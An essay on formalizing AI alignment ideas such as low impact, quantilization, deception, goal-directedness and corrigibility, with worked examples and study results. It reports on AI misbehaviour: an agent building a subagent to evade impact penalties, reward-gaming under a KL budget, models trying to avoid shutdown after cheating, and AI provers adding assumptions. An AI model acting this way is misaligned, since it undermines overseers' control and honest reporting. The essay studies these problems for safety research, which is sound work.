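Armstrong later described a way around these penalties. Suppose the robot builds a subagent that has the same goal but no impact penalty. The robot can stay idle while the subagent works. Under the stepwise baseline, if the robot skips an action, the subagent still carries on, so everything the subagent does becomes part of the baseline. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a subagent completely undermines every impact measure under this baseline, including the one based on billions of questions. The robot may still incur a penalty for building the subagent, but only once, and the size of the penalty depends on how far into the future the formula extends.

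Under the inaction baseline, a subagent makes no difference to measures that don't refer to a particular agent, but AUP's measure concerns what the robot itself can achieve. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* discusses how subagents can undermine such penalties. In the vase example, a helper might gain control of the whole house while keeping the robot's own scores for the vase and the window at exactly 10, so the penalty would be zero.

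A helper therefore defeats the baseline that handles the rescued vase correctly. The inaction baseline is harder for a helper to defeat, at least for some measures, but it gives the robot a reason to break the vase it has just rescued.

### Green cells

Most of these tests used tiny worlds with a single possible side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on John Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent moves through the grid and earns rewards for making or removing certain patterns. The paper said AUP needed more research before anyone could use it in a world this large and changeable.

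Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried it a year later in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They used a single auxiliary reward, which a small neural network produced after 100,000 steps of random exploration. The task reward ignored green cells, and the side-effect score measured how far the final green patterns differed from what they would have been without the agent. They compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no penalty. For each task, they usually generated four sets of eight levels, trained agents five times on each set, and tested them on the same levels.

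| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, with few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Agents with a simpler penalty, for every cell that differed from its starting state, protected green cells even better than AUP did in two of the tasks, but earned less reward. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, they usually earned no reward. When the researchers made AUP's penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving, as Armstrong and Levinstein had feared.

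These results are good evidence that AUP could protect something the reward left out, at least in its 2020 versions. They are weaker evidence that it defines low impact, since green cells counted as side effects only because the designers chose them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps AUP's structure but allows other scoring functions in place of the auxiliary goals. Its method adjusts λ while the system runs, to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That makes λ easier to set, but someone still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable.

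### Choosing from the top one per cent

The main formal proposal for mild optimization is the quantilizer, from MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor. As MIRI explained when announcing Taylor's paper in 2015, a quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each possible action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from what is left. When q is 1, it imitates the person, and as q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions the person might take.

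A quantilizer concentrates all its probability on a fraction q of the base distribution, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If D(a) is an action's probability under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Now suppose every action has a hidden cost c(a), never below zero, which the utility function leaves out. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q]c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

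The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of an action sampled from the base distribution. If q is 0.01 and the base expected cost is 0.001, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.1.

For example, suppose a person is equally likely to take any of a thousand actions, one of which causes a disaster with a harm of 1. The person's expected harm is 0.001. If the disastrous action has the highest utility score, a maximizer always takes it. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 picks at random from the top ten actions, so it causes the disaster a tenth of the time, which is exactly the limit.

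Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the most expected utility of any strategy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. It gives the best actions as much probability as that limit allows and the others none. This is close to the kind of argument Turner recommended for definitions, because a few stated requirements leave essentially one answer.

The requirements are about hidden costs, but MIRI described quantilization as a formalization of "satisficing", or stopping at good enough. If a person's typical action would do the job well, a quantilizer still picks from the top 1% of the person's actions, and if all the person's actions are bad, it picks a bad one.

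### What the base distribution has to supply

The proof requires that costs are never negative. Suppose 99 of a hundred equally likely actions each have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other has a hidden cost of 99. The average cost is zero, so the bound of a hundred times the average is also zero. But if the bad action has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 always takes it and incurs a cost of 99. Carey (2019) proved in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that if hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If hidden benefits are unlimited but costs are limited, either imitating or maximizing offers a better guarantee than anything in between.

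The guarantee also covers only a single decision. If a disaster takes a sequence of three steps and the agent quantilizes each step separately with q at 0.1, the full sequence can become a thousand times as likely as it was under the base distribution. MIRI reported in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

The distribution must not react to the agent's method either. A discussion under *When to use quantilization* gives the example of hiring a teacher at random from those with the best test results. This works if only a limited number of teachers get good results by teaching to the test, but not if all of them exploit the tests as far as they can. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where such a trusted heap would come from.

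Carey tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. In each, an agent that maximized the given reward found a trick, such as trapping the pinball between two bumpers to score endlessly. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true objective in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one of the control tasks, and only with q at 0.01. In pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee limits hidden losses but doesn't ensure better performance than the people being imitated.

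### How mild is a quantilizer?

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about agents that people can redirect covers quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, which gives every option the same probability. Suppose the chess robot's options are Off, Checkers and Chess, each with a base probability of one third, and q is 0.5. The robot then picks its favourite option two thirds of the time and its second choice one third of the time. It is more likely to stay on than to shut down in four of the six possible preference orderings, the same number in which a maximizer stays on.

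Changing only the base distribution, so that Off has a probability of 0.98 and each game 0.01, makes the robot behave very differently. It shuts down 96% of the time even when Off is its last choice, because the two games make up only 0.02 of the 0.5 probability it keeps. "Mild" therefore describes how far the agent departs from the base distribution, and whether it behaves safely depends mostly on that distribution.

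### Staying close to a trusted person

Nobody can write down exactly how a trusted person would act, so designers usually train a model to predict that person's actions. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed how this can go wrong by studying the KL penalty that developers use to keep a language model near its original behaviour. The penalty is closely related to quantilizing, because if an agent makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the base model does, its KL divergence from that model is at most log(1/q).

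Suppose a person would never take some disastrous action, but a model of that person assigns it a probability of 0.001. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 might then take the action a tenth of the time. Taylor's inequality still holds, but its base cost is calculated from the model's probabilities rather than the person's actual behavior, for which the cost would be zero.

Cohen and colleagues argued that the problem is worst in new situations. Their idealized imitator considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Any explanation has a variant that matches it until some event that has never happened, then predicts actions that pursue reward as effectively as possible. Past data can't distinguish the two, so the variant has less weight only because it is a longer program. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the variant keeps at least about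 a millionth of the original's weight. An agent that switches to the variant's behaviour therefore incurs a one-time penalty of about 20 bits, however long it continues.

The theorem therefore shows that once something simple and unprecedented happens, some policy earns nearly the most reward possible while staying close to the imitator, no matter how safe the imitated person was. More training data helps very little, because the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex extremely slowly as data is added.

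They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student, and a trained agent played a teacher who received more reward the more positive the student's replies were. The agent's KL divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 over a whole conversation. A limit of 10 allows the agent to always do something that the original model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. The agents learned to say little or nothing, because a silent student counted as neutral, which gave half the maximum reward each time. Another model compared transcripts and chose the original teacher over the agent with a limit of 10 about 85% of the time, and over the one with a limit of 20 about 89% of the time.

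Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment doesn't test their whole theory. Their argument requires a behaviour that is simple because it earns reward, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment does show an agent using its budget early to get into a simple habit, then using little more of it to keep to that habit.

One proposal is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of the person's behavior assigns it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the person. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator.

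### Several definitions and one

Low impact has several rival definitions, which disagree about cases that people find easy. Some of the disagreements come from faults, as when a definition leads the agent to take away the customer's sushi. Others arise because the definitions measure different things, such as how much the world differs from one without the AI, which states remain within reach, or how much the agent's own abilities have changed. A robot that reveals a family's secret may do great damage while its own abilities hardly change. Someone who saw AUP's formula without its name would probably think it described passivity, or keeping one's options as they were. AUP grew out of relative reachability, so their agreement is weak evidence that both capture the same idea.

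The idea of low impact has therefore split into separate ideas, and no formal version seems to capture any of them fully. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still called formalizing low impact "elusive". Applying the original phrase required judging which changes matter, and each formula leaves part of that judgement to the choice of baseline, weights or task reward.

Mild optimization has one leading definition, quantilization, so there is less to compare. *When to use quantilization* derives it as the strategy with the best guaranteed result when hidden costs are limited only on average under the base distribution. But this derivation makes the same assumptions about costs as Taylor did, so it isn't independent support. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* explores an alternative, agents that don't use a utility function. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and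 Security* (2025) separates limits on how strongly an agent optimizes from limits on how far ahead it plans. It predicts that the first kind would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts the agent everywhere.

The quantilizer formalizes only part of mild optimization. It defines exactly what it means to depart only a limited amount from behaviour that people already trust, and comes with a proof of what that limit guarantees. It doesn't cover stopping when the result is good enough, which people also meant by not pushing an objective to its extreme.

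## Which alignment ideas get formalized, and which do not?

Power-seeking, Goodhart's law, corrigibility, low impact and mild optimization have theorems about them, but many other alignment ideas don't. In the 2021 debate about deconfusion, Shimi listed several valuable ideas that had not been formalized, including deception, myopia, the orthogonality thesis and convergent subgoals. Researchers have since proposed many definitions for some of these ideas but very few for others.

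### Deception

Shimi's list was slightly out of date about deception. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) had already reviewed several definitions in modal logic, which can express what someone believes. Philosophers had argued for decades about how to define deception. The traditional definition, causing someone to believe what is false, covers honest mistakes, so some added that the deceiver must intend to mislead.

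In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli published a definition of deception for AI systems that uses causal models of games. Roughly, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to believe something false that the first agent doesn't believe.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses this approach to test for intention using behaviour alone. A defender, who is usually strong but occasionally weak, can defend or retreat, and an attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. The defender's best policy is to defend even when weak. But if the attacker were never going to attack, the defender would choose the honest policy of retreating when weak. The defender therefore bluffs in order to prevent an attack.

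Other researchers left intention out. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception only by whether a signal systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measure how much further a listener's beliefs are from the truth after a conversation than before it.

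Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and a buyer starts by giving each a probability of 0.5, so the buyer's errors add up to 1. The seller hints at a garage, which raises that probability to 0.9 and the total error to 1.4. The seller then truthfully describes the garden, the buyer becomes certain of it, and the total falls to 0.9. By this measure, the seller has left the buyer better informed, although the buyer now expects a garage that doesn't exist. The 2023 definition applies to each belief separately, so the hint is still deception if the seller meant to mislead.

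Abdulhai and colleagues also checked their measure against ordinary judgement, which few people in alignment have done for a definition. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 dialogues were. The new measure correlated at 0.788 with their ratings, the highest of the five measures tested. But the runner-up, at 0.738, measures only how far the listener's beliefs move, in any direction, so an honest seller can score high on it. A measure can evidently match people's ratings on a sample of dialogues and still be a poor definition.

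*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes intention part of deception again. In one example, two coin tosses determine whether a system says it will trade on inside information and whether it says it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it says it will make the trade and hide it, though nothing in the system aims to mislead anyone.

Shkolnikov also criticizes experiments in which researchers tell a language model to secretly choose something and later ask what it chose. The model may not have chosen anything until they asked. This objection seems to apply to *Lying to Win* (2026), which copies a guessing game at one point and asks each copy about a different remaining object. The paper counts the model as deceptive if every copy answers no. Those answers are inconsistent, but they conceal a choice only if the model had already made one.

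The definitions differ mainly over intention, which philosophers already disagreed about before anyone applied the idea of deception to AI. Language models make the dispute harder to settle. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Many researchers work without a definition. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal one.

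### Goal-directedness

Shimi's own failed definition was of goal-directedness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a formula. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some level of competence, than by guessing at random:

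goal-directedness = average log P(choice, given the goal) − average log P(choice, at random)

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes it wants cheese also gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of its choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores about 0.69.

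A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making the score negative when the mouse does worse than chance. The score also grows with the number of choices, so a mouse that makes ten such choices correctly scores 6.9, though it doesn't necessarily want cheese more than a mouse that makes one. The formula seems to measure how much evidence there is that a system has a goal, which is one way MacDermott and colleagues describe it, rather than how strongly the system pursues that goal.

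Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a maze has no cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. This isn't much of a problem for the formula, which gives every mouse in that maze a score of zero. Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. If the mouse has only ever encountered one piece of cheese, and only when hungry, all three goals predict the same behaviour and get the same score.

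MacDermott and colleagues mention four earlier lines of work on goal-directedness or the related idea of agency, going back to 2016, and one paper that appeared after theirs was accepted. More recently, *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) proposes another definition of agency, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) looks for signs of goals inside the model because behavioural tests have weaknesses. None of these approaches has become standard. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) still describes people as measuring agency "pending a definition".

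### Convergent subgoals and the orthogonality thesis

Theorists have formalized convergent subgoals in several ways, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defines three versions of instrumental convergence with different strengths. But experimenters don't necessarily use these definitions. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tests language models on six kinds of task drawn from the classic informal list of drives. Another model scores each answer between 0 and 1, and the threshold for counting it as an instance of instrumental convergence is 0.5.

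The orthogonality thesis still has no accepted formal version. Bostrom proposed it in the same 2012 paper as the instrumental convergence thesis. It says roughly that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the thesis appears trivially true because every reward function has an optimal policy, but this is only because the model specifies the goal separately from the agent's ability to pursue it. Someone who thinks a very intelligent agent would come to reject a bad goal denies that the two are separate. Testing the thesis would require a model of intelligence that leaves open whether they are.

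Myopia, the idea of an agent that doesn't plan beyond the near future, has a similar problem. Setting the discount factor γ to zero describes an agent that cares only about its next reward, but it doesn't establish whether training a system on immediate rewards will produce such an agent.

| Idea | Informal source | First formal version | Rival formal versions | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Philosophy | 2016 or earlier | At least five since 2023 | At least one paper uses the causal approach, while others write their own definitions |
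| Goal-directedness | Dennett | 2016 or earlier | At least seven, including definitions of agency | Researchers cite several, but none is standard |
| Convergent subgoals | Omohundro and Bostrom | 2016 | At least four | Theorists extend them, while some experiments use the informal list |
| Orthogonality thesis | Bostrom | None accepted | None accepted | People still argue about it in prose |

### Why do some ideas get theorems?

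Researchers tend to start by formalizing ideas that suit the tools they already have. MacDermott and colleagues, for example, adapted a method for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour, and used diagrams designed for a single agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best choice depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The method therefore works best for a single agent, although people worry about the goals of AI systems largely because those systems will deal with people.

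Researchers also keep the part of an idea that they can prove things about. The power-seeking theorems, for example, leave out the stronger claim that Thorstad thinks the case for existential risk needs. The same thing can happen when people check proofs by computer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models human oversight of AI and includes seventeen theorems checked in Lean, a computer language for writing and verifying proofs. These theorems cover the part of the model about how quantities are ordered. The paper states that its harder inequalities were not checked in Lean and would need a separate project.

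Failed attempts are much harder to find than successful ones. In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell posted a proof about natural latents, their attempt to define concepts that different minds would share. Two other researchers found a mistake that nobody could fix, according to a note now at the top of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. When Lorell announced a new proof in August 2026, a commenter mentioned spending about two weeks trying to get an AI model to prove the same thing before giving up. Outsiders would probably never have heard of that attempt without the comment. Anyone who counts only published theorems will therefore overestimate how often confidently held ideas turn into mathematics.

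Formal work also carries prestige. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says that formalizing and measuring power-seeking "moves the question beyond intuition". But it defines power-seeking as moving towards states that keep options open, so whether AI systems will seek power over people depends as much on intuition as before.

People may also remember an idea as important because someone formalized it. The theorems may be one reason power is now the best-known part of the argument about convergent subgoals, although neither Omohundro nor Bostrom emphasized it. The effect has limits, since the older list of drives was used again in the 2026 experiments on language models.

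### What do cheap proofs change?

A natural latent of two observations accounts for everything they have in common, and one can work it out from either observation alone. If two thermometers hang in the same room, the room's temperature explains why their readings agree, and either reading is enough to estimate it. Lorell and Wentworth wanted to show that if an approximate natural latent exists, there is also one that is a function of the observations, with a total error at most a fixed multiple of the original's. In 2025 they thought this multiple was 9.

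Lorell spent about a month working with language models on the new proof, which he announced in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. The proof, written in Lean, gave a constant of 1,771, and he described it as unfit to print in prose. Other people, also working with AI models, soon brought the constant below 7. One of them suggested a stricter version of the theorem, but agreed that it was false after someone posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5, a language model. AI can therefore make it easier to disprove false claims as well as to prove true ones.

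Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used generative AI in a project on programs that can read each other's code. Levine reports that an automated pipeline writes the proofs of cooperation. Suppose two programs each cooperate only if they can prove that the other will. They will both cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though their rule looks circular. One can prove that if a proof of their cooperation exists, they will find it and cooperate. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a standard system of arithmetic that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. So a proof that both programs cooperate exists.

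Lean can confirm that this argument is valid, but it can't confirm that the argument describes collusion between AI systems. Duclaux and colleagues represent collusion as mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They note that real AI systems rarely see each other's full code, and extend the model to programs with only partial information.

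There is one gap between an idea and its mathematical definition, and another between that definition and the code that a computer checks. *AIProver* (2026) needs a separate judge to decide whether a theorem in Lean means the same thing as the original written theorem. *Lean Atlas* (2026) calls such a mismatch a "semantic hallucination" and offers a tool that picks out the definitions a person should check. Neither the judge nor the tool can determine whether the original theorem was about the right idea.

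The second gap caused a mistake in the discussion of natural latents. A participant wrote a Lean proof for any number of observations and was happy with its definitions, but then noticed that it covered weak natural latents instead of strong ones. A strong latent can be worked out from any single observation, while a weak one may take all the observations but one. These are the same when there are only two observations, as in the original case. With three, a latent that takes two observations to work out is weak but not strong. The participant later added a proof for the strong kind.

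Lorell's original statement was better protected against translation errors, because someone else had already formalized the same conjecture without AI, and connected Lorell's proof to that version with a small amount of extra code. A translation error is less likely when two people's versions agree. But both were translating the same mathematical statement, so their agreement doesn't show that the statement captures the idea of a shared concept.

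If AI makes proofs easier to produce, researchers may also feel less pressure to change a definition until a proof works, since they can keep the definition they want and leave the hard part to a machine. But the commenter with the independent version had also seen AI models add assumptions to make a proof easier, which is another way of changing the problem to get a proof. Assumptions can also be open and deliberate. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), which has machine-checked results about AI systems that improve themselves, assumes some statistical claims and uses tables to show where.

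As proofs become easier to produce, researchers probably favor questions that a machine can check even more. One participant used a lot of computing power on the natural latents theorem while doubting that it mattered much for the wider research on shared concepts. There don't yet seem to be machine-checked versions of the causal definition of deception, MacDermott and colleagues' formula or the 2021 power-seeking theorems.

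### Is being easy to formalize a sign of clarity?

There is some truth in the argument that this selection is harmless because clear ideas are the ones that fit existing tools and lend themselves to proof. For example, "Cooperate if you can prove that the other program will" is almost a program already, so logicians could study it with little interpretation.

Ease of formalization does not seem to be a reliable sign that an idea is clear, though. Deception and goal-directedness have many formal definitions, but researchers still disagree about what both words mean. The orthogonality thesis is hard to formalize because it depends on the idea of intelligence, which nobody has modelled well enough. Yet most people who argue about the thesis seem to understand roughly what it claims and disagree about whether it is true.

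Agreement between independent definitions is a better sign that an idea is clear than the existence of one definition, because almost anything can be given some definition. Levine compares attempts to define a goal from two traditions. Economists describe an agent that maximizes utility, while some neuroscientists describe one that tries to make its observations match a probability distribution. If an animal's distribution gives a normal body temperature a probability of 0.9 and a low one 0.1, being cold is surprising, and the animal acts to avoid it. An agent that maximizes utility makes the same choices if its utilities are the logarithms of these probabilities, and its utility is then ln 9, or about 2.2, higher when it is warm than when it is cold.

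The neuroscientists' agent values learning about its surroundings for its own sake, while the economists' agent values information only if it helps with something else. The translation also works only for goals that add up over time and depend on what the agent observes, so it leaves out a robot that wants to play exactly ten rounds of checkers before chess. Within those limits, the agreement between the two traditions is some evidence that preferring one outcome to another is a clear idea, though people still disagree about how to measure goal-directedness.

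## How much should a later theorem raise confidence that the idea was clear?

The agreement between the economists' and the neuroscientists' definitions of a goal is evidence that the idea was clear only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if it were unclear. The same is true of any later theorem. If researchers can prove something about almost any idea, a theorem is very weak evidence that the original idea was clear.

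### Two probabilities

Suppose that "clear" means that the people who used an idea before anyone formalized it had roughly the same coherent notion in mind. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a theorem supports this. It is the chance that the theorem would exist if the idea had been clear, divided by the chance if the idea had been unclear, and both chances have to be estimated. Multiplying the old odds that the idea was clear by this ratio gives the new odds.

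For example, someone might start with even odds that an idea was clear, and think that 60% of clear ideas and 30% of unclear ones eventually get a theorem. The ratio is 2, so a theorem raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. The table compares this with two other cases. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has counted how often either kind of idea gets a theorem.

| Evidence | Chance if clear | Chance if unclear | Ratio | Confidence, starting from 0.5 |
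|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some theorem exists | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Independent definitions agree | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.91 |
| A theorem exists, but proofs are cheap and almost any idea gets one | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.51 |

Independent definitions are fairly unlikely to agree even when an idea is clear, but their agreement is strong evidence of clarity because it is much rarer when the idea is unclear. If the agreeing definitions come with a theorem, one shouldn't multiply the 10 by the 2 from the first row. Someone who already knows about the theorem should multiply the odds by only 5 on learning that the definitions agree.

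The starting confidence matters too. Someone who was 20% confident that the idea was clear should be only 33% confident after hearing of a theorem, and 71% confident after hearing that independent definitions agree.

Proving more theorems doesn't necessarily raise confidence that the idea was clear. Carnap measured the fruitfulness of a logical concept by the theorems it leads to. Shepherd and Justus (2015), in *X-Phi and Carnapian Explication*, reply that almost any set of axioms has infinitely many theorems, and that an inconsistent set produces a vast number. They conclude that the content of the theorems matters more than their number.

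People who prove a theorem about an informal idea don't always claim that the idea was clear beforehand. Nayebi writes that corrigibility is "no longer a hazy ideal", which implies that it used to be one.

### What makes a theorem better evidence?

The 0.03 in the table depends on people with different notions in mind rarely arriving at the same definition. But two teams may both use MDPs because they learned the same methods. If they would then agree 15% of the time even about an unclear idea, the ratio falls from 10 to 2, and their agreement is no stronger evidence of clarity than a single theorem.

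Confidence should also rise somewhat if the people who introduced an idea accept a later definition as what they meant. They don't always accept one. Von Mises, for example, declined to change his theory of randomness after Ville's theorem. But people's memories of what they meant can shift to fit later work, and they may be tempted to accept a theorem that makes them look far-sighted. Their acceptance is more convincing if they had said which cases mattered before seeing the definition.

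Carnap wanted an explication to begin with examples, and these are useful here too. Listing them in advance stops researchers from choosing only the cases that their definition handles well. Turner warned in *Math That Clicks* that working only from intuitions to mathematics can "amplify confirmation bias", as it did for the castaway. If the idea is unclear, people may struggle to agree on the list even before the mathematics starts.

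Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, tried something similar in 2022. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he challenged readers to write down principles for a corrigible AI before he published his own a day or so later. One reader wrote fifteen in about 40 minutes, including that the AI's ultimate goal should be to stop existing. Another objected that this AI might destroy the world so that nobody could build it again. The exercise is weak evidence either way, because Yudkowsky had already published some of his principles and hadn't set a rule for measuring how well the lists agreed.

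A definition that changes little between drafts is modest evidence that the idea was clear. Researchers may express a clear idea badly at first, or accept the first definition that leads to a proof even though their idea is unclear. The reason for each change matters more than the number of changes, since they may have changed the definition so that it again fits a case they had agreed on, or only to make a proof work.

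A surprising consequence is a better test, because nobody could have designed the definition to fit it. If people accept a consequence they hadn't expected, the definition probably matches something they already believed, provided they accept it by thinking about the case and not because a textbook taught them to. Harms's formula for keeping people in control failed this test.

### Do failures show that an idea was confused?

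Suppose capable researchers fail to define a clear idea 40% of the time and an unclear one 80% of the time. One failure then lowers confidence that the idea is clear from 0.5 to 0.33. Three failures would lower it to 0.11 if they were independent, but they usually aren't. A clear idea can still be hard to express in the mathematics people know, so later attempts may fail for the same reason as the first.

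An impossibility theorem can even be a sign of clarity. For example, logicians needed a definite idea of what a program is before they could prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Similarly, Nayebi's result about single reward functions limits one way of building agents without showing that the five shutdown requirements are confused.

Other impossibility theorems show that principles people took to be parts of one idea contradict each other. Either the idea is inconsistent or somebody has misstated a principle. One way to find out which is to ask people about a case where the principles conflict.

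For Kleinberg's clustering axioms, the case could be the six groups of houses that move apart into three distant pairs. Someone who readily says there are now three groups never believed the consistency axiom, so the axiom misstated their idea. For "same size", one could ask whether there are fewer even numbers than whole numbers. People might say yes because the odd numbers are missing, then no when they see each whole number paired with its double. If both answers still seem right to them after some thought, the conflict is in the idea.

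### What if nobody has formalized it?

In the table's first row, 40% of clear ideas and 70% of unclear ones never get a theorem, so the lack of a theorem lowers confidence that an idea was clear from 0.5 to 0.36.

This assumes that those figures apply to ideas people have tried to formalize. If nobody has tried to formalize half of the clear ideas and half of the unclear ones, then 70% of clear ideas and 85% of unclear ones have no theorem, and the lack of a theorem lowers confidence only to 0.45. People may not have worked on an idea because it is unfashionable or useful enough in plain words.

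If proofs were easy to produce, a missing theorem would be more informative than an existing one. With the numbers in the last row, a theorem raises confidence only to 0.51, but the lack of one lowers it to 0.33. Even then, the ideas without theorems might not be the vaguest, as the example of the orthogonality thesis suggests.

### Putting an idea to use

People can also show that they understand an idea by using it successfully. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games with labels for how much power each action brings. The measure adds up physical energy, money, effects on well-being and social influence. Unlike POWER, it explicitly includes influence over people, and experimenters can use it to compare agents without proving anything. But the total depends on how much weight money gets relative to social influence, which the ordinary idea of power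 doesn't settle.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests a formal method for turning an agent's goal into one that accepts updates. In one simple environment, agents with the transformed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents without it almost never did. In another experiment, the researchers told language models to pursue a transformed version of the goal of passing tests, and this stopped the models from trying to avoid shutdown for cheating.

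These results show that the definition is exact enough to use. They are weaker evidence that the original idea was clear, because the same people wrote the definition and decided what counted as success. The evidence would be stronger if one team built an agent to be corrigible and another team, knowing only the word "corrigible", tested the agent and agreed that it was.

### Measuring agreement

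The most direct way to find out whether people share an idea is to have them sort the same cases separately. They will agree on some by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each answer yes half the time, they agree on half the cases by chance. If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable and values above 0.8 as strong agreement.

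A high rate of agreement can hide a disagreement about meaning. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests when AI agents should ask before acting. Two reviewers judged whether 200 actions were correct and agreed on 95.5% of them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.173. Both had called nearly every action correct, so they would have agreed on about 94.6% by chance. They disagreed about whether "correct" covers an action that is safer than the expected one but not equivalent to it.

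Raters have agreed much more about deception in at least one study. In *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) had two experts on deception by language models independently label 600 responses from one model. The scenarios put the model under pressure to mislead, for example by playing down a medicine's side effects. The experts' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.836 for the responses and 0.870 for the thoughts the model wrote with them. Researchers who define deception differently may therefore still agree about most examples, though two specialists in the same field are more likely to agree than two people without that shared background.

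Other studies have found much less agreement. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which examines persuasion, deception and coercion between AI systems, pairs of annotators gave the same yes-or-no answer 68% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) measures how well AI assistants support people's ability to make their own choices, an idea close to leaving people in control. When 468 people rated 900 responses, the average agreement between one person and the mean of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. The raters were online workers and may have lacked knowledge or time, so the low figure doesn't necessarily show that the concept is unclear.

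People are also poor judges of whether others share their concepts. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked about 1,800 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. People who saw the same question twice gave the same answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time. On most questions, people expected about two thirds of the others to agree with them, regardless of how many actually did.

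The result suggests that a research group's confidence that everyone means the same thing is weak evidence that they do, although two people can disagree about what a finch resembles and still agree about which birds are finches.

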